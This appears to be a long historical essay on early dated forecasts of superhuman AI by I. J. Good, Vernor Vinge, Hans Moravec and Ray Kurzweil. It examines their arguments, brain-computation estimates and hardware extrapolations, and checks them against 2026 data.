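# Early dated predictions of superhuman AI: Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

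## Good and Vinge: the intelligence explosion and its first dates

Forecasts of when machines will match or surpass human intelligence are almost as old as the electronic computer. Researchers now call these forecasts AI timelines and usually state them as probabilities spread over years. Early forecasts often gave a single year or a range, without probabilities.

Four writers produced dated forecasts of superhuman AI or related milestones between 1959 and 2005. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, thought it more likely than not that a machine able to design its own successors would be built before 2000. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity and expected it between 2005 and 2030. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made a narrower forecast of when affordable computers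 would reach hardware parity, meaning as many useful operations per second as a human brain performs. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test (a text conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a human) in 2029. He used Vinge's word for a broader transformation of human capability, which he forecast for 2045.

This section covers Good and Vinge together because both predicted when an intelligence explosion would occur, in which machines improve machines faster than people can follow. Good supplied the argument for expecting one.

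### Good's argument

The argument takes up one paragraph of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

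Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Because the definition covers every intellectual activity, it includes skill at machine design. The third step is a little less secure, since being better than people at design is not the same as being able to design something better than oneself. Still, people would by then have built a machine cleverer than themselves, and it is reasonable to expect a cleverer designer to do the same. The fourth step also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first successor is 50 percent more capable than the original, the next 25 percent more capable than that, the next 12.5 percent, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, but capability levels off at about 2.4 times that of the first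 machine. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the premises only make it plausible.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how much more an ultraintelligent machine would cost than a human-level one. B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if someone could build one, twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. Good gave no derivation of the factor of two. If the step from ordinary to superhuman ability were very expensive, machines might stay at human level for a long time.

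The four steps describe what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists. They don't give a date for the first one, and they would be equally sound or unsound whenever it arrived.

In the 1965 text, Good supported a date by giving reasons to think the project feasible and worth paying for. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and thought computers would probably gain a speed advantage over the brain of about a million to one. But the cortex's five billion or so neurons, each with thousands of synapses, all work in parallel, so he assumed that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel" too, perhaps a vast artificial neural network whose elements communicated by tiny radio transmitters. Such a network might learn the meanings of words from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve the problems of semantics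 first.

Good argued more playfully for funding. An earlier estimate had put the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of one Keynes before seeing results, but expected that what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would attract large grants.

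These considerations are sensible, and some are far-sighted, but Good gave no calculation linking them to the year 2000. He introduced his conclusions as primarily "the opinions of the writer".

### Good's four dates

The 1965 date was the third of four. Good first offered one in a lecture for IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is 13 to 30 years, or about 1972 to 1989 if counted from 1959. The guess applied only if such a brain was built within a hundred years, which Good called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He could therefore have put the chance of its arriving after 2059, or never, at almost half.

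Good wanted the number to judge how much money should be spent on artificial brains. The main argument against early success was how many neurons the human cortex has, and Good noted that the chimpanzee has almost as many. In favour of early success, electronic parts might be more reliable than neurons and, within ten years, perhaps a million times as fast. Evolution had taken a very long time, but it was wasteful and blind, whereas engineers could select intelligently. Programs on general-purpose computers had already had some limited success.

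Good expected a useful artificial brain and an ultraintelligent machine to arrive almost together, though the first is a more modest goal. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it neared a "critical size", after which there would be only a short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. A good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In 1949 lectures quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), John von Neumann had already described a critical size of automaton below which machines can only build simpler machines, and above which the process can become explosive.

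In 1962 Good gave a second date, based on different reasoning. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. Good reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so the hard part is probably building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would then cost many times as much as the lizard, but "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more. Its makers could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, with no error range for the year, at a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

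The lizard argument treats time spent in evolution as a measure of engineering difficulty. That is a rough proxy, since evolution was not directed at producing a Newton. Its billions of years may have gone into problems that engineers can skip, or it may have quickly solved something that engineers find hard. The argument does explain why Good thought the last stretch would be cheap, both here and in the "double the cost" remark three years later.

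In 1965 Good wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, rather than naming a single year. He had drafted the text in April 1963, soon after guessing 1978, and amended it slightly in May 1964. By 1970 his forecast was "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004, according to Muehlhauser. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good relied on a previously published argument to predict an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades", and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and thought the discussion worth having even if the chance of an early machine was small.

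| Year of publication | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his expected date sixteen years later. He deserves credit for revising it, but every revision kept the event about a generation away. Many of his contemporaries expected a longer wait. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Only 27 percent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50.

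Published forecasts then became rare. The collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate of the brain's. Vinge based his date on the same kind of extrapolation, whereas Good had weighed considerations and guessed.

### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. Von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann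 had ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and accepted that machine intelligence would run away as Good described. He complained that Good had not followed the argument through, because such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also gave a reason to expect the change to be fast. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test designs in their heads instead of in the world. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would be roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals.

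The target was wider than Good's, since Vinge counted four ways of reaching it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge thought the work on networks and interfaces, which the talk grouped as "intelligence amplification", was probably an easier route than AI alone, because it starts from a brain that already works. Having several routes was also a reason for confidence that one of them would succeed. But the routes are not fully independent, since a stall in computer hardware would set back all four. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and added in 2003 that the biological one does too, indirectly.

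Hardware progress, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, was also the main basis for Vinge's thirty-year forecast. The writer Charles Platt had privately objected that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, and Good's record supports him. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can never fail if each generation repeats it, because the deadline keeps moving. Vinge responded by giving fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." These dates made the forecast checkable, but they didn't explain why this generation of enthusiasts should do better than the last, unless the hardware curve itself was the explanation.

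Vinge did not show how the trend produces those two years, but he probably based them on an estimate he mentions in the talk. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Counting from 1992 gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. Vinge also took the hardware trend from the 1988 book in which Moravec made that estimate.

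Vinge also argued that the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would not appear until hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. If so, the window for superhuman AI should open and close some years after the window for hardware parity, but it closes two years earlier. Either Vinge expected parity early in the workshop's range, or the forecast left very little time for the software. Intelligence amplification partly resolves this difficulty, because it does not have to wait for a machine equal to a whole brain.

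### How Vinge thought the forecast could fail

The prediction could fail by misjudging the brain's computing power. A minority at the 1992 workshop thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand takes about 15 years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about 50, so computers would match the brain in about 2007 in the first case and about 2042 in the second.

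Vinge feared that the Singularity might never come at all. Better chips require ever more complicated design work, and at some point engineers can only keep up by automating it. If machines never became clever enough to take over that work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further. Vinge wrote that this would look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress".

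Ten years later, Vinge thought this had missed the strongest objection. In notes from 2003, included with the reprinted talk in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he saw software as the main danger, because people might have all the computing power they need and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He half-seriously proposed a law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If the hardware's effectiveness doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware would produce at most slow, steady progress in what computers can do.

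Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) turned this into a scenario called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Large software projects fail, so demand for faster chips falls, manufacturers slow down, and hardware stops improving even though physics would allow further progress. The signs to watch for are larger and larger software failures, followed by a levelling off in hardware improvement.

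Through all this Vinge kept the same dates for seventeen years, whereas Good's expected date slipped by sixteen years in eight. The 2003 notes describe Vinge's range as "reasonable". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, warned a computing conference against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", although his own forecast rested on one. He still rated the Singularity the most likely non-disastrous future. When friends asked whether events were on schedule, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, restated the window and added that hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's track.

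### The dates in December 2026

All of Good's dates have passed. The range he gave in 1959 ended in 1989, the single year was 1978, the century ended in 2000, and the last margin of error ended in 2004. No machine built in those years came close to meeting the definition. In 1965 Good gave only better-than-even odds, so one miss cannot refute that forecast, but four misses in the same direction suggest that he consistently underestimated the difficulty.

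Vinge's dates have held up better than Good's. His early limit was right, since nothing resembling the Singularity happened before 2005. The thirty years of his original forecast ended in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead.

Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. AI has gone a long way towards meeting that standard in mathematics. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98 percent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-open problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

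Current systems fall short of the "all" in Good's definition. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the two leading models averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the standard for an employee. These tasks come from one organisation, and another employer might see different results. But Good's machine has to outdo the best person alive at everything, so a system that falls below a competent employee in ordinary office research is not ultraintelligent, whatever it can prove. Mowshowitz cites the writer Ethan Mollick's term for a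 system that is close to general intelligence but uneven, "jagged AGI".

Vinge's definition is harder to apply, because in his 1993 talk he referred to "greater than human intelligence" without specifying at which tasks. A mathematician could argue that it has arrived. But in 2007 Vinge described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is close to Good's standard, and the systems of 2026 do not meet it.

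Machine design is the activity that matters most for the intelligence explosion, and AI's role in it has grown quickly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Good's 1965 argument assumed that a machine would surpass people at everything before it began to design its successors, but this design work has begun while machines' abilities are still uneven and people still supervise. That looks more like what Vinge called a soft takeoff, a transition lasting years or decades instead of hours or days. Such a transition may have no single year that everyone accepts as its date.

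## Moravec: when hardware would match the brain

Vinge took his hardware trend from Hans Moravec, who worked for more than twenty years on how much computing the human brain does and when a machine that does as much would be cheap. In the 1970s Moravec was trying to steer a robot vehicle by television camera at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) reported that a program needed several minutes to process each picture, whereas the human eye handles about ten pictures a second. He concluded that the computers used in AI were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow.

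In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. That alone would not produce intelligence, since someone would still have to write or train the software. To connect the two, Moravec claimed that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers.

### The 1998 calculation

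Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do some of the same work. The calculation has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so it needs 100 million instructions per image.
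3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The first three steps draw on experience with working programs. The fourth assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec called this step a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

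The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg criticized this step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which includes Moravec's replies. Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. That would cut the estimate to 1 million to 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg wrote, apparently by mistake, that Moravec's figure was too small. He also tried counting signals between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones and should get the most computing out of each unit of volume. He admitted that his estimate could be too high or too low, because the retina might be more or less dense in computation than the rest of the brain.

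To estimate the date, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, using data from about 150 machines. He chose $1,000 because a machine that does a person's work is worth buying only if it costs less than the person. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. On this trend, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

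The following arithmetic is illustrative and not Moravec's own. AI programs in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to work with, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take about 17.6 doublings. That gives a date near 2016 if each doubling takes 12 months, 2024 if each takes 18 and 2033 if each takes 24. A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years, so Moravec could be badly wrong about the brain and still be roughly right about the decade. The pace of doubling matters more. Moravec wrote that parity would come in the 2020s "at the present rate", but the yearly doubling he reported would have brought it sooner.

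### How the estimate changed

The 1998 figure was a hundred times Moravec's first one. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives the history.

| Published | Operations per second | Method | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 10^12 | Switching in neurons compared with switching in circuits | About $1 million of linked processors, in ten years |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
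| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

The dates in the middle row come from Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He later remembered the forecast differently. In the 2004 account, the book predicted human-level computing power in a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, also gives the price as $10,000. The forecast in the book was bolder, with the same power available for $1,000.

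Moravec's supercomputer forecast came true early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had spent about $6 million linking 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran at more than 10 trillion operations per second.

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, but his date for a $1,000 machine to match it hardly changed, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. He also allowed some time for software. In the 1998 preface, he expected robots to have humanlike competence, not just the hardware for it, in about forty years, after three earlier generations with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey.

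### The big freeze

If AI depends on computing power, it should have advanced further during thirty years of rapidly improving computers. Moravec argued that AI researchers had not benefited from the improvement. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but in what he called the "big freeze", the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely equal to an insect.

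Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, blamed shrinking budgets for the lack of growth in computing power per AI program before 1990. AI programs ran on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each move to a cheaper machine offset the gain in computing power per dollar. After 1990 prices had little further to fall, so power per program began to double every year. In the 1990s computers learned to read print and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across the country.

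The timing fits, and Moravec also argued that faster hardware made better methods practical, as well as speeding up old ones. Programs for reading print on 10 MIPS machines relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn the shapes from examples, which worked better.

The economist Robin Hanson saw two gaps in the argument. If progress depends on the speed of a typical researcher's computer, he argued, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. He also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much processing. Those researchers chose problems that they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, and faster computers might not help there.

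Moravec answered the first point with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget get it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. So he conceded that the number of experiments people can run also limits progress. On the second point, he replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both fast processing and vast stored knowledge. He still thought that computing power was setting the pace of progress in 1998.

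### The Deep Blue argument

Moravec thought chess supported his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of the estimate for a whole brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were closely matched, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30.

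But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The 1/30 is just Deep Blue's power divided by Moravec's figure for the brain. If that figure had been ten times higher, the efficiency would have been 1/300, which sounds no less plausible, and the match would have seemed to support the higher figure equally well.

Later chess programs weaken the argument further. According to *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Stockfish, a modern program, plays at Deep Blue's level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. By Moravec's figures, personal computers of that time ran at 10 to 30 MIPS, about a hundred-thousandth of the power he credited to Deep Blue. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish reaches a rating of about 3,000 on 1997 hardware, while Kasparov's rating that year was a little over 2,800. How much computing world-class chess requires depends enormously on the program,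 so we can infer very little about the brain from what one program requires.

### Were ideas missing, or speed?

According to Moravec, John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory and supervised him, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Thirty years later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of the 1970s would have been sufficient "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to equal a person at a task, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. He also reported that most AI researchers thought fundamental new ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict the date of human-level AI.

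Moravec thought early computers' skill at arithmetic had misled McCarthy's generation. The machines did the work of thousands of clerks, which made them look more powerful than brains, but people are extraordinarily bad at arithmetic and use billions of neurons to handle about one digit a second. Vision is a fairer comparison because evolution has refined it for hundreds of millions of years, and the computers of the 1970s were very bad at it.

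The record since then partly supports each of them. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the computing power available for training leading AI systems has grown about 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective every year. So ideas have contributed almost as much as computing power. But they did this by making large computers more productive, and nobody has shown that a 1970s machine could run anything like a human-level program.

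### Yudkowsky's objection to biological dates

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, turned doubts like McCarthy's into a general case against dating artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote much of the essay as a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec of 1988. He argued that the arrival date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available;
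- how much people know about cognition and algorithms;
- how much computing power AGI requires, given that level of knowledge.

Moravec had a graph for the first but nothing comparable for the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to make the date unreliable. Yudkowsky also denied that the brain's speed sets a minimum for the computing power AI needs. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, where a chip can do them very quickly in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the reverse. Evolution is also unlikely to have found a nearly optimal design for general intelligence, because general intelligence evolved recently. A good enough designer could therefore manage with less computing power than the brain uses, and a poor one might fail with far more.

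The essay unfairly has its imaginary Moravec predict AGI in about 2010. *Mind Children* gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer, and by the mid-1980s the real Moravec thought AI researchers were unlikely to get one. This does not affect the essay's logic, because a correct date for the hardware would still not be a date for AGI.

A better answer is to try to estimate the missing factors. Yudkowsky's main target was Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train an AI system, rather than run one, and included a term for improving algorithms. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports her results as a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. In 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices but had estimated algorithmic progress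 at about 30 percent a year when it was about 200 percent. When John Crox put newer data into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

Alexander concluded that the method had largely worked and that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not happened. Still, the forecast was off because it used the wrong rate for how people learn to use computers better, which was the second item on Yudkowsky's list. The corrected date also benefits from hindsight.

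This objection applies more strongly to Moravec's method than to Cotra's, because his has no term for algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has improved by only about 49 percent a year since 2023, so a forecast based only on hardware misses most of that fall in price.

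### Who would pay for the computing

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's brain estimate. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available for less. David Villa, another commentator on the 1998 paper, replied that a little more money might buy a machine better than a human, which could then improve itself. Moravec answered that the true cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed it would pay off.

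Moravec underestimated how much people would spend on AI hardware. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $60 billion in AI chip sales in the last quarter of 2025.

In the same paper, Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on large central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then copy the result into great numbers of cheaper machines. This is close to how companies now build and sell AI, except that most of the copies run in data centres and not in robots. Copying undermines the argument that spending $20 million on one artificial human is a waste, because the cost of a trained program that a million customers can use comes to $20 per customer.

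The computing needed for training also makes brain parity in a $1,000 machine a less useful milestone. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. A computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about 32 years to train it, and GPT-3 was far from human-level. Developers of such systems need much more than one brain's worth of computing, and they paid for it before a brain's worth cost $1,000.

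### What $1,000 buys now

Moravec's date for his own target of 10^14 operations per second was about right. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies operations by the number of bits in each. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, $1,000 buys about 9 × 10^13 operations per second, just short of his target. Consumer hardware is similar. Ponce, in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, shows that a 2022 graphics card delivered over 50 billion operations per second per dollar, or about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000.

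These figures make the hardware look somewhat better than it is, because they are theoretical peaks and leave out the rest of the computer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also excludes electricity and cooling. The units differ too. MIPS counts the varied instructions of a general-purpose processor, whereas the modern figures count arithmetic operations on chips that reach full speed only when running thousands of similar calculations at once. Moravec encountered this difference in 1992, when he tried a robot program on a parallel machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

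The larger uncertainty is still how much computing power it takes to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part) are enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. His main method, which adds up the signalling between neurons, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

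Carlsmith also found Moravec's retina estimate too simple. The retina does more than detect edges and motion; it can, for example, anticipate movement and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest a figure of 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's. But these networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

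The table applies Epoch AI's price to these estimates and assumes that computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, its recent average. It is illustrative and treats all operations as equal.

| Operations per second to match the brain | Cost in chips, end of 2025 | When $1,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | About $110 | Already |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | About $1,100 | 2026 |
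| 10^15 (probably enough, for Carlsmith) | About $11,000 | About 2032 |
| 10^17 (high end of Carlsmith's range) | About $1.1 million | About 2043 |

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists far higher estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. Those are for emulating a particular brain in detail, including its chemistry at the top of the range, whereas Moravec wanted only a machine that could do what a brain does.

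## Kurzweil: how 2029 and 2045 were calculated

Like Moravec, Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computing power $1,000 buys and extended the curve into the future. He took it much further than Moravec did, past the point where a $1,000 computer matches the computing power of one human brain, to the point where it matches that of all human brains combined.

Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) expected the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but called this "just the precursor". The Singularity would come later, when machines were redesigning themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow.

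### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement also rises. For computing, the argument runs:

1. Each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, so computing power per dollar grows exponentially.
2. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which raises the growth rate.
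3. Any one technology reaches its limits eventually, but then another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

Kurzweil's evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The essay also has a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N yearly spending on computing. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing people buy, N × V. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to N × W. If spending is constant, W and V grow exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. His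 algebra slips at this point and produces an exponential of time squared, which grows more slowly. But the curve he fitted to the data has the right form:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

To get a year from this curve, Kurzweil needed a target in calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result for one brain was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He multiplied this by ten billion people to get a target for the human race.

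| Target | Calculations per second | Date for $1,000 | Date for one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 | 2059 |

The formula does produce these four years. Like Moravec's method, it is not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. A tenfold error in that estimate moves the first date by only about three years.

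Kurzweil's model is much more sensitive to the assumption that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. If each advance is harder to find than the last, so that computing power grows only with the square root of knowledge, the model gives linear growth under constant spending. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because separate innovations often multiply each other's effects, but the only real test is whether the curve keeps bending upwards.

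### How the dates developed

Kurzweil ended his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, and later wrote that he had found it hard to see beyond that point. But *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave scenarios for each decade up to 2099, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). In April 2002 he bet publicly that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

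In 2005, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain by 2020, three years earlier than he had predicted in his 2001 essay. He had halved his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10^16 calculations per second, but that explains only about one of the three years. His date for matching all human brains also moved, from 2049 to the mid-2040s, and he based his 2045 prediction on this later estimate.

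### The arithmetic behind 2045

The calculation is in Kurzweil's third book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it with page references. It runs:

1. A brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26.
2. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005 and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030.
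3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
4. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's spending will buy 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second.
5. That is 10^35 / 10^26 = 10^9, or a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The multiplication is correct. Ten billion people is a high estimate for 2005, but using the true population would barely change the date. The ratio of a billion is less informative than it looks, because it follows from dividing a trillion dollars by the $1,000 that buys computing equal to all of humanity's.

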